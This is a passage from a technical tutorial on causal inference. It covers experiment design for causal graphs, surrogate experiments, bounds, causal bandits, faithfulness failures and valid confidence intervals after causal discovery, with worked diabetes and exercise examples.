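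If we can wait for each result before choosing the next variable, three experiments always direct the whole chain, because each one roughly halves the piece that is left. If we have to fix the design in advance, we need five, because we must randomise at least one end of every edge. So adaptive designs help with some graphs, although they can't improve on N − 1 in the worst case. But the experiments in a fixed design can all run at the same time, for instance on different cells with the same gene network.

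Finding the best fixed set of variables in a large graph takes a long search. Ghassami and colleagues instead add one variable at a time, choosing the one that directs the most further edges on average. They prove that a variable never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one within it. By a standard theorem, their method therefore achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible average, provided we calculate the averages exactly.

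### Directing only the edges that matter

A single query rarely needs the whole graph. If an effect in the chain depends only on the edge A₁—A₂, one experiment on A₁ is enough. Choo and Shiragur's 2023 paper on subset verification studies designs that direct only a chosen set of edges. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, explain that this work distinguishes verification, which checks a proposed DAG, from search, which starts without one. If an expert believes that A₁₀ is the first cause, one experiment randomising A₁₀ tests that account of the whole chain, while a search can take three experiments.

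When an effect in an MPDAG fails Perković's criterion, Guo and Perković's result gives us a starting point, the first edge of a shortest path that violates the criterion. We can randomise whichever end of that edge is easier to control, apply Meek's rules to the directions this reveals, and repeat until the effect is identifiable from the graph.

This procedure runs an experiment only if the effect still depends on an unknown edge direction, but it does not guarantee the lowest total cost.

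### Finding hidden common causes by experiment

Xu and Zhang design experiments for graphs that may contain both hidden common causes and feedback loops, where variables affect each other. Earlier designs allowed for one or the other. Their procedure works in four stages:

1. Find out which variables affect which others, directly or indirectly, and which belong to the same loop.
2. Find the direct effects.
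3. Use independence tests to find hidden common causes of variables with no arrow between them.
4. Find hidden common causes of variables joined by a single arrow.

The last stage needs a different test, because two variables joined by an arrow are dependent whether or not they share a hidden cause. This test compares what happens when we observe a variable with what happens when we set it. In the smoking example, smokers' risk of cancer was 0.38 higher than non-smokers' in the survey, but a trial would find that smoking raises the risk by only 0.18. If nobody had measured the genotype, this gap would reveal that smoking and cancer share a hidden cause.

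The procedure can't detect a hidden common cause of two variables that directly affect each other. For the tasks in the first three stages, the number of experiments and the number of variables each one controls are within logarithmic factors of the lowest possible in the worst case. But in the basic version an experiment may have to control all but one of the variables. Xu and Zhang also give a version that limits how many variables each experiment controls.

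### Replacing an experiment that nobody can run

Sometimes we can't randomise the treatment but can randomise another variable, which is called a surrogate experiment. Its results, combined with observational data, may identify the effect we want. This can work even when we know the direction of every edge in the graph but hidden common causes prevent identification from observational data alone.

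Suppose gym membership (G) affects exercise (X), which affects diabetes (Y). Suppose also that half the people are keen on sport and, independently, half are well-off, but the survey records neither trait.

- Everyone who is keen or well-off belongs to a gym.
- The chance of exercising is 0.2, plus 0.3 for members and another 0.3 for keen people.
- The risk of diabetes is 0.6, minus 0.1 for people who exercise and minus 0.4 for those who are well-off.

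The graph is G→X→Y, with one two-headed arrow between G and X and another between G and Y. The true effect of exercise is −0.10, but the ID algorithm fails to identify it because G, X and Y form a hedge.

The raw difference in risk between people who exercise and people who don't is −0.16. This exaggerates the benefit of exercise because members exercise more and are more likely to be well-off. Adjusting for membership gives −0.05, which understates the benefit. Members who are not keen on sport must be well-off, so wealth keeps the risk low among members who don't exercise.

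Now suppose we can't make people exercise but can decide at random who has a gym membership. Two rules of the do-calculus give the effect:

1. P(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), do(g)), by rule 3, because membership affects diabetes only through exercise.
2. P(y | do(x), do(g)) = P(y | x, do(g)), by rule 2, because assigning memberships closes every back-door path from exercise to diabetes.

So we compare people who exercise with people who don't within the same arm of the membership trial. The risk is 0.30 for those who exercise and 0.40 for those who don't, a difference of −0.10. The usual comparison between arms would instead measure the effect of the membership, which is −0.03.

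The formula assumes the graph is correct, and the membership trial can't rule out a hidden attitude that directly affects both exercise and diabetes. If there were one, people who exercise would differ from those who don't even within one arm, and the comparison would be wrong.

Maringgele and Etesami trace the theory behind such calculations to Bareinboim and Pearl, who introduced it in 2012 for experiments on a designated set of variables. In 2019 Lee and colleagues extended it to any collection of experiments, a problem called general identifiability. In 2022 Kivva and colleagues gave a sound and complete algorithm that reduces this problem to a series of runs of the ID algorithm.

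The exercise trial that records only weight (see the section on counterfactual questions) is also a surrogate experiment, because the survey gives the risk of diabetes at each weight.

The experiments need not come from the population we want to know about. Park and Lee work through a case with four variables, A, B, C and Y, where we want the effect of A on Y but can't set C. One source provides ordinary data from a population that differs from ours only in what determines A. The other provides an experiment that set both A and C, in a population that differs only in what determines C. Writing P₁ and P₂ for the two sources, they derive

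P(y | do(a)) = Σ P₁(c | a, b) P₂(b, y | do(a, c)), summed over b and c.

Neither source is enough alone. The first shows how C responds to A and B. The second shows how B and Y behave for given values of A and C, and setting C removes the only difference between that population and ours.

### Finding the cheapest sufficient set

When several surrogate experiments would work, we want the cheapest. Maringgele and Etesami cite a 2025 paper by Akbari and colleagues that treats this choice as a hitting-set problem. We must randomise at least one variable in every hedge that blocks the query, so we look for the cheapest set of variables that includes at least one from each.

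The gym example has only one hedge, and randomising either membership or exercise breaks it. If assigning exercise costs ten times as much, we should randomise membership. If a hidden attitude also affected exercise and diabetes, the two would form a hedge by themselves. Membership is not part of that hedge, so only randomising exercise would be enough.

The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Elahi and colleagues later translated it into standard optimisation problems, which good software can solve, and their method runs orders of magnitude faster in practice. Both papers assume the causal graph is known. If the graph is only partly directed, a set that suffices for one compatible DAG may not suffice for another.

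### Narrowing the bounds

If no affordable experiment identifies the answer, one of them may still narrow the bounds. In the survey, the effect of exercise lies between −0.64 and 0.36 if we allow hidden common causes of any kind. An experiment that measured the risk of diabetes if everyone exercised would shrink the width of this interval from 1 to 0.5, whatever it found, because the risk if nobody exercised would still lie between 0.22 and 0.72.

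Usually the new width depends on the result, which we don't know when we choose the experiment. Maringgele and Etesami therefore compare experiments by the greatest width that could remain. In their example, here retold as a drug and recovery, people choose for themselves whether to take the drug:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Did not take the drug | 0.3 | 0.4 |

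The query is the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which here is the share of people who would recover with the drug but not without it. With these data alone, Tian and Pearl's bounds on it are 0 and 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

One possible experiment gives everyone in a random sample the drug. From the table, the recovery rate p must be between 0.2 and 0.9, and the width that remains is:

- p, if p is at most 0.5
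- 0.5, if p is between 0.5 and 0.6
- 1.1 − p, if p is above 0.6

The width cannot exceed 0.5. Giving nobody the drug also guarantees a width of at most 0.5, and running both experiments guarantees at most 0.4. For instance, if 50 per cent recovered with the drug and 40 per cent without it, the share would lie between 0.1 and 0.5.

Experiments can differ in ways the guarantee doesn't show. If every possible result were equally likely, the average remaining width would be about 0.37 after giving everyone the drug and 0.47 after giving it to nobody. Running both experiments settles the question for some results. For example, if 20 per cent recovered with the drug and 60 per cent without it, nobody would need the drug to recover.

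Choosing the best set of experiments within a budget is NP-hard too, and calculating the guaranteed width for each candidate is slow. Maringgele and Etesami use two quick tests to discard candidates that can't help:

- The ID algorithm succeeds on the experiment, so the existing data already predict its result.
- The variables that the experiment sets cut off its outcomes from every hidden influence that matters for the query.

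An experiment that fails the first test adds no new information, so it is useless in any combination. One that fails the second test is useless by itself but might help when combined with others. Together, the tests discarded an average of 74 per cent of candidate experiments on random graphs and 63 per cent on 11 standard networks.

On 26 small graphs, the tests took about 6 milliseconds per graph and reduced 152 candidates to 48, cutting the solver's time from at least 7.4 hours to 1.1 hours. But of the 42 remaining candidates that the solver finished, 34 guaranteed no improvement. The solver is the main limit. Given a minute per problem, it bounded the query in 12 of 25 random cases with five variables, but only one of 25 with seven.

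### Physical activity and diabetes

Maringgele and Etesami apply the method to 5,833 adults in a US health survey from 2017–2018. They ask how physical activity affects the probability of *not* having diabetes. Their graph allows a hidden common cause of activity and diabetes, and assumes that health insurance affects diabetes only through activity. From the data alone, they bound the effect between −0.445 and 0.419, an interval of width 0.864.

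| What we would find out | Cost | Guaranteed reduction in width |
|---|---|---|
| How insurance affects activity and diabetes | 1 | 0 |
| Share of people in whom activity causes diabetes | 1 | 0.44 |
| Diabetes rate if nobody were active | 2 | 0.36 |
| Diabetes rate if everyone were active | 2 | 0.50 |
| The share above, and the rate if everyone were active | 3 | 0.50 |
| The share above, and the rate if nobody were active | 3 | 0.78 |

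The best single experiment, making everyone active, is not part of the best pair. Choosing each experiment on its own merits can therefore waste money.

No trial can measure the share in the second row, so it stands for an assumption, such as that activity never causes diabetes. Its cost represents the burden of committing to that assumption. Under the assumption, the effect lies between 0.074 and 0.419, so activity helps on average. But the table puts assumptions and trials on one scale, which makes it easy to forget that an assumption can be wrong in a way that a well-run trial can't. A full trial with both arms would have a cost of 4 on that scale and would identify the effect without the assumption.

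The ranking also depends on whether we compare guaranteed or average reductions in width. An experiment on insurance may not reduce the width at all, but averaged over the possible results it reduces it by 0.49, slightly more than the no-harm assumption does. The best choices for budgets of 1, 2 and 3 were the same in all 50 resampled data sets. They also did not change when we allowed insurance to affect diabetes directly in the graph, although the initial width rose to 1.

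### Choosing actions while learning

Sometimes we care less about the size of an effect than about finding the best action. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an action, sees a reward and tries to earn as much as possible. In a causal bandit, an action sets any selection of variables to chosen values. If the variables are binary, the agent can set each one to 0, set it to 1 or leave it alone, so nine variables besides the reward allow 3⁹ = 19,683 actions.

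A causal graph can rule out many of these actions before the agent tries anything. Suppose X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects the reward Y, and a hidden variable affects both X₂ and Y. Of the nine possible actions, the four that set both variables are redundant, because setting X₁ makes no difference once X₂ is set. Doing nothing is never better than the best setting of X₁, because it averages over the results of different settings. Four actions remain, two for each variable.

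Keeping only the actions on X₂ would be wrong, even though X₂ is the direct cause of Y. Park and Lee give a model in which X₂ is 1 when exactly one of X₁ and a hidden coin is 1, and Y is 1 when exactly one of X₂ and the same coin is 1. The coin's two influences cancel, so Y equals X₁. Setting X₁ to 1 earns the reward every time, while setting X₂ breaks the cancellation and earns it half the time.

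An agent that knows only a PAG must keep every action that could be best in some graph the PAG represents, but it can discard many. In the PAG A ∘–∘ Y ∘–∘ B, where A and B are not adjacent, either A or B might affect Y, but not both, because A→Y←B would be an unshielded collider, which the data rule out. The agent should therefore try setting A and B separately but never needs to set both at once. If A and B are binary, this leaves five of the nine possible actions, including doing nothing.

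For larger PAGs, Park and Lee give an algorithm that takes a set of variables and tries the possible directions of the edges at those variables and at the reward. It accepts the set if intervening on those variables could be best in at least one of the graphs. They prove that the accepted sets include an optimal action. Their 2026 paper corrects their 2025 version, which used a simpler graphical test for redundant variables. A counterexample shows that this test accepted some sets in which no single graph makes every variable useful.

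They tested the method on six simulated problems, each with 50,000 rounds and 100 runs. In the largest, with ten variables, the algorithm kept 54 of the 19,683 actions. The agent used Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. Its average total shortfall, compared with always taking the best action, was:

| Actions available | Number | Shortfall |
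|---|---|---|
| All | 19,683 | 4,930 |
| Those with no redundant variable in at least one graph | 1,593 | 771 |
| Those that could be best in at least one graph | 54 | 31 |

The smallest set of actions had the lowest average shortfall in all six problems, with both learning methods tested. The gain was sometimes modest, as in one six-variable problem where keeping 89 of 243 actions reduced the shortfall only from 970 to 625. Removing actions does not always help. In another problem, a different learning method did slightly worse with 627 actions than with all 2,187. The agent received the correct PAG in every test. A PAG learned from a finite sample might lead it to discard the best action before it starts.

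## Checking the graph and the answer for error

Tests of identification do not detect errors in the graph, and a wrong graph can still lead to an estimate, often with a narrow confidence interval. Most wrong graphs come from an incorrect independence test result or an unmeasured common cause.

### Effects that nearly cancel

Suppose a new survey measures exercise (X), weight (Z) and blood sugar (Y) on continuous scales. Exercise lowers weight, and weight raises blood sugar, but people who exercise also drink more sugary sports drinks. In suitable units:

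- Z = −0.6X + noise
- Y = 0.28X + 0.5Z + noise

X and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The covariance of exercise and blood sugar is 0.28 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.02, which gives a correlation of about −0.018. With 1,000 people, a test at the usual 5 per cent level misses this correlation about 91 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 24,500 people.

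When the test misses it, the PC algorithm goes wrong as follows:

1. It treats exercise and blood sugar as independent and removes the edge between them.
2. Both variables are still adjacent to weight. Since they seemed independent without conditioning on weight, the algorithm makes weight a collider, X→Z←Y.
3. Every edge now has a direction, so every effect passes Perković's criterion.
4. No path of arrows leads from weight to blood sugar, so the effect of weight on blood sugar comes out as exactly zero.

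The true effect is 0.5. Missing one correlation removed a real edge and reversed another, and the finished graph has no undirected edge that might lead us to suspect an error.

Outside knowledge can expose the mistake. If the survey measured blood sugar after weight, the order of measurement contradicts the arrow from blood sugar to weight. But if the software overrides the arrow to match that order, we may never see the contradiction.

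Faithfulness rules out exact cancellation, but this example needs a stronger assumption. A distribution is strongly faithful at a threshold λ if every partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero is larger than λ in absolute value. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how often linear models fail this condition. They generated random graphs and drew each coefficient uniformly between −1 and 1. With ten variables and an average of only two neighbours each, the share that failed was:

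| Threshold | Share of models that fail |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | about 70% |

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.01, a study needs about 78,000 people.

The problem gets worse when many paths connect the same variables. Uhler and colleagues prove lower bounds on the share of models that fail. For ten variables and a threshold of 0.01, the bound is about 9 per cent if the graph is a tree, and above 99.99 per cent if one variable affects eight others that all affect a tenth. Ruling out weak coefficients helps in sparse graphs but makes little difference in dense ones.

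These shares depend on how one draws the coefficients, and many of the failures would not affect a given query. Still, they undermine the usual argument for assuming faithfulness, which is that exact cancellation has probability zero.

*Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) describes a method that avoids assuming faithfulness by using experiments on one variable at a time. It reports only the arrows that pass a test and limits the chance of reporting any false arrow, but it may miss weak arrows.

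### Other errors from small samples

Some errors lose information instead of creating false certainty. In the diabetes survey, all three arrows depend on the edge between family history and diabetes. With a sample of 200 people, we would miss that edge about two times in three. The graph would then have no arrows, just as if the survey had not asked about family history.

Errors can also produce a graph that no DAG fits. Two tests may put arrowheads at both ends of the same edge, or the arrows may form a cycle. Ni notes that the order of the variables can also change the PC algorithm's result in a finite sample. It is therefore worth rerunning the algorithm with a different variable order and with stricter and looser tests to see which arrows remain.

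### A missing common cause

Suppose exercise has no effect on blood sugar, but a health-conscious attitude affects both. In standardised units, the attitude's effects are 0.5 on exercise and 0.4 on blood sugar, with both made positive for simplicity. Exercise and blood sugar then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

An analyst who knows that exercise came first, and assumes no hidden common causes, will draw X→Y and call the effect identified. With 10,000 people, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.18 to 0.22. The estimate is wrong, and a larger sample would narrow the interval without removing the error.

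We can also do the calculation in reverse. A hidden cause completely explains a standardised association of 0.20 only if its effects on the two variables multiply to 0.20, for example if each is about 0.45. We can then judge whether any unmeasured variable is likely to have effects that strong.

Measuring more variables can reveal the hidden cause. Suppose living near a gym affects only exercise, and family history affects only blood sugar. Gym proximity and blood sugar are then independent, so exercise is a collider between them, which puts an arrowhead at the exercise end of X—Y. Family history and exercise are also independent, which puts an arrowhead at the blood sugar end. In a large sample, these conflicting arrowheads suggest a hidden common cause rather than a chance error, and we should switch to a PAG.

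If exercise also affects blood sugar, the sign of a hidden cause is less clear. Gym and blood sugar are then dependent whether or not we condition on exercise, so the algorithm draws a false edge between them. An edge with no believable mechanism is a reason to look for a hidden cause.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

An ordinary 95 per cent interval assumes that we chose the graph before seeing the data. If we use the same data to find an edge and estimate its strength, the estimate is likely to be too large, because a large association led us to include the edge.

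Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery*. They generated mutually independent variables, learned a graph from the data, picked one of its arrows at random and calculated an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect. With ten variables, the interval missed the true effect of zero more than 5 per cent of the time, even with 10,000 rows of data.

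We can check this roughly by hand. At that sample size, the learning method adds an edge only if the correlation is more than about three standard errors from zero. Ten variables form 45 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair passes this threshold is about 10 per cent. Whenever that happens, the interval excludes zero.

When there are real effects, choosing the wrong graph causes further error because we may adjust for the wrong variables. In *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*, Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024) simulated dense graphs with ten variables and a partly known time order. After they ran the PC algorithm, ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect less than 65 per cent of the time at every sample size they tried.

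### Intervals that allow for a wrong graph

The simplest remedy is to split the sample, using one part to learn the graph and the other to estimate the effect. This removes the bias from using the data twice, but leaves less data for each step. It also does not correct a wrong graph. In the blood sugar example, learning the graph from half the sample would make it even more likely to miss the correlation, and estimating the effect from the other half would not correct the zero.

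Gradu and colleagues instead add random noise while choosing the graph, which limits how closely the graph can fit chance patterns in the data. They then widen the intervals to allow for the graph's remaining dependence on the data. For intervals of equal width, their method usually recovered the graph better than splitting did. But like splitting, it guarantees coverage only of the quantity estimated using the chosen graph, which may not be the true effect.

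Chang and colleagues aim at the true effect:

1. Run the PC algorithm 50 or 100 times, adding random noise to every test statistic and lowering the threshold for keeping an edge.
2. Discard any result with a cycle or clashing arrowheads.
3. Calculate an interval for every DAG that the remaining graphs allow.
4. Combine all the intervals.

With a well-chosen threshold and enough runs, the intervals contained the true effect about as often as those of an analyst who knew the true graph. At the recommended threshold, only about 7 per cent of runs produced a usable graph. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, and the method still assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

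They also applied the method to measurements of 11 proteins in 7,466 cells, to estimate the effect of one protein, Erk, on another, Akt. They assumed that Akt does not affect Erk. Six of 100 runs gave usable graphs, which produced 22 candidate estimates. The combined interval was 0.84 to 0.94. Earlier experiments had confirmed that Erk affects Akt, but had not confirmed the size of the effect.

Kang, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery*, use similar runs to report uncertainty about the graph itself. They give the usual PC graph and a radius, which is how many added or removed edges might separate it from the true CPDAG. In 600 simulated data sets, the single PC graph was often wrong, while regions of this kind had good coverage. They chose a stricter threshold than Chang and colleagues, which made the regions much smaller.

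*Confidence in Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty in Linear Causal Models* (2023) gives a way to build intervals that account for uncertainty about both the graph and the size of the effect in linear models whose noise terms all have the same variance. As Ni explains it, the method keeps every effect value that fits the data well enough under at least one graph. The result can be zero plus a separate range of other values.

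### When one interval is not enough

Such gaps are useful. In the diabetes survey, the effect of exercise is −0.10 or −0.28, depending on which of two models is true, and both models generate the same data. A valid 95 per cent interval must contain −0.10 at least 95 per cent of the time, because that may be the true effect, and the same applies to −0.28. It therefore contains both values, and everything between them, at least 90 per cent of the time. Its average length is then at least 0.9 × 0.18, or about 0.16, however many people we survey. Two short intervals, one around each value, would be just as valid and much more informative.

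*How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version for linear models with normal noise. If the list of candidate graphs includes the true one, combining the intervals computed from each graph gives a valid answer whose total length shrinks as the sample grows. If the answer must be a single interval, there may be no valid one that shrinks.

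Zhao's main example has the same structure as the survey with a gym variable. We know that living near a gym affects exercise, but not whether weight affects exercise or exercise affects weight. If a is the coefficient on the edge between exercise and weight, and b is the effect of weight on the outcome, the two possible effects of exercise differ by ab. Either of two edges might be weak:

- If exercise and weight are only weakly linked, a is close to zero, and so is ab. We may choose the wrong graph, but the mistake costs little.
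- If the gym barely affects exercise, we can't use it to find the direction of the other edge. The difference ab can still be large, so an interval that is always valid has to stay long.

Zhao calls the first kind of weak edge benign and the second malignant. To test whether an edge is malignant, we delete it, work out which directions are still known and apply Perković's criterion. If the effect is no longer identified, the edge is malignant. Otherwise, we also need to check the other graphs that could explain the data. The theory covers one weak edge at a time.

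Even a benign edge can make an ordinary confidence interval cover the true value less often than its stated rate. In one version of the example, Zhao compares two common ways of choosing between the graphs. One picks the graph whose independence test has the larger p-value, and the other keeps a default graph unless a test rejects it. In large samples, the worst-case coverage of the resulting 95 per cent intervals is at most 89 per cent for the first rule and 73 per cent for the second.

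### Effects that stay identified across different graphs

Sometimes we can't decide between graphs that are not Markov equivalent, but the effect is the same in all of them. *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence*, from June 2025, gives a condition that guarantees this. It applies to partly directed graphs without cycles that combine undirected edges with arrows pointing the same way round, and the data must satisfy the independences that every candidate implies. For a single treatment, the effect is the same in every graph if:

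- the effect passes Perković's criterion in each graph, and
- for each pair of graphs, either the treatment has the same parents in both, or the two become Markov equivalent once we delete the arrows into the treatment and keep only the outcome and its ancestors.

We can then use the formula from any of the graphs.

For example, suppose we know that weight affects exercise in the diabetes survey but are unsure whether family history affects weight. One candidate graph has an arrow from family history to weight and the other has no edge between them, so the graphs are not equivalent.

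Weight is the only parent of exercise in both graphs, so the effect of exercise is −0.10 in both. The parents of weight differ, but the graphs become identical if we delete the arrow into weight, so the effect of being overweight is also the same in both, +0.36. We adjust for family history in only one graph, but the adjustment does not change the effect because family history and weight are independent in the table.

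If the candidates differed instead on whether the gym affects exercise, the condition could fail. Without the edge from the gym to exercise, the edge between X and Z would lose its direction, and the effect of exercise would no longer meet Perković's criterion.

The first part of the condition is necessary. The second part is sufficient, but nobody has shown that it is necessary, so an effect that doesn't meet it may still be the same in every graph. The result also applies to the exact distribution rather than to a sample from it. If family history has a weak effect on weight that the sample is too small to reveal, the two formulas will give slightly different answers.

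*Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) describes a related way to find adjustment sets that are likely to stay valid if the learned graph contains certain common errors.

### Learned graphs against real interventions

The strictest test of a learned graph is whether it predicts the effects of interventions. Biologists can now run such tests on a large scale by disturbing individual genes and measuring the activity of many others in single cells.

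The best-known benchmark of this kind, CausalBench (2025), contains more than 200,000 measurements from two human cell lines under interventions. It scores learned networks against known biology and the effects of disturbing genes. According to *Livestock Multi‐Omics Integration*, methods that learned from interventions did not do significantly better than those that used only undisturbed cells. This is disappointing because a method that used interventions had done best on the larger yeast data set.

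*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* reports that established methods based on causal theory did worse in CausalBench than more empirical methods. Some of that gap may come from tuning, since researchers developed the empirical methods with the benchmark in mind.

A second benchmark, geneRNIB (2025), uses eight measures of performance on five data sets. Simple models based on correlation often beat more complex ones there, as Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) report in *When Does Gene Regulatory Network Inference Break?*

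Real data can't easily show why causal methods fail, because many problems occur together. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues therefore simulated networks of 25 genes, usually with 800 cells, and introduced seven problems one at a time. They compared six methods, using a score that equals 1 when a method ranks every true edge above every false one.

With clean data, the two best causal methods scored above 0.94. A causal method also did best at the most severe level of six of the seven data problems. The exception was dropout, where the equipment records zero for a gene that is active at a low level. When dropout affected 80 per cent of the readings, plain correlation beat every other method, although its score had fallen by 0.28. Two other non-causal methods lost about 0.7. Hidden common causes hurt all the methods and left little difference between them.

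These simulations probably overstate how well the causal methods work. Every gene had the same noise variance, which can reveal the causal order, and one of the causal methods ordered the genes by their variance. Ni warns that variance patterns have made other simulated tests too easy. The main score also ignores the direction of edges, so a method can score well even if it gets the directions wrong.

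The benchmarks on real cells have a weakness too, because they can penalize a correct graph. If disturbing gene A changes gene C only through gene B, the correct graph is A→B→C with no arrow from A to C, but a benchmark may count the missing arrow as an error. Even so, these results give little reason to trust an arrow in a learned gene network until an experiment has tested it.

### A checklist for someone else's claim

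Suppose a newspaper reports that exercise cuts the risk of diabetes by 28 percentage points and cites the diabetes survey. We can check the claim in this order:

| Question | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|
| 1. What exactly is the query, and does the sample represent the people it is about? | The total effect of exercise on diabetes in the whole population. We need to know how the survey chose its participants. |
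| 2. What class of graph does the analysis assume? | A DAG with no hidden common causes. If we allow them without restriction, the effect could be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.36. |
| 3. Does each arrow direction come from data, time order, an experiment, an expert or a language model? | The data direct the three arrows into diabetes. The arrow from exercise to weight is the analyst's opinion. |
| 4. Is the effect identified if we keep only the well-supported directions? | No. The path X—Z→Y starts with an undirected edge. |
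| 5. Do the data contain enough people in every group that the formula compares? | Yes for −0.28, since half the population exercises. If weight affects exercise, we also need overweight people who exercise, who are 10 per cent of the population. |
| 6. Does the conclusion change if we reverse the least certain arrow? | The effect shrinks to −0.10. Exercise still lowers the risk, but the survey does not support the figure of 28 points. |
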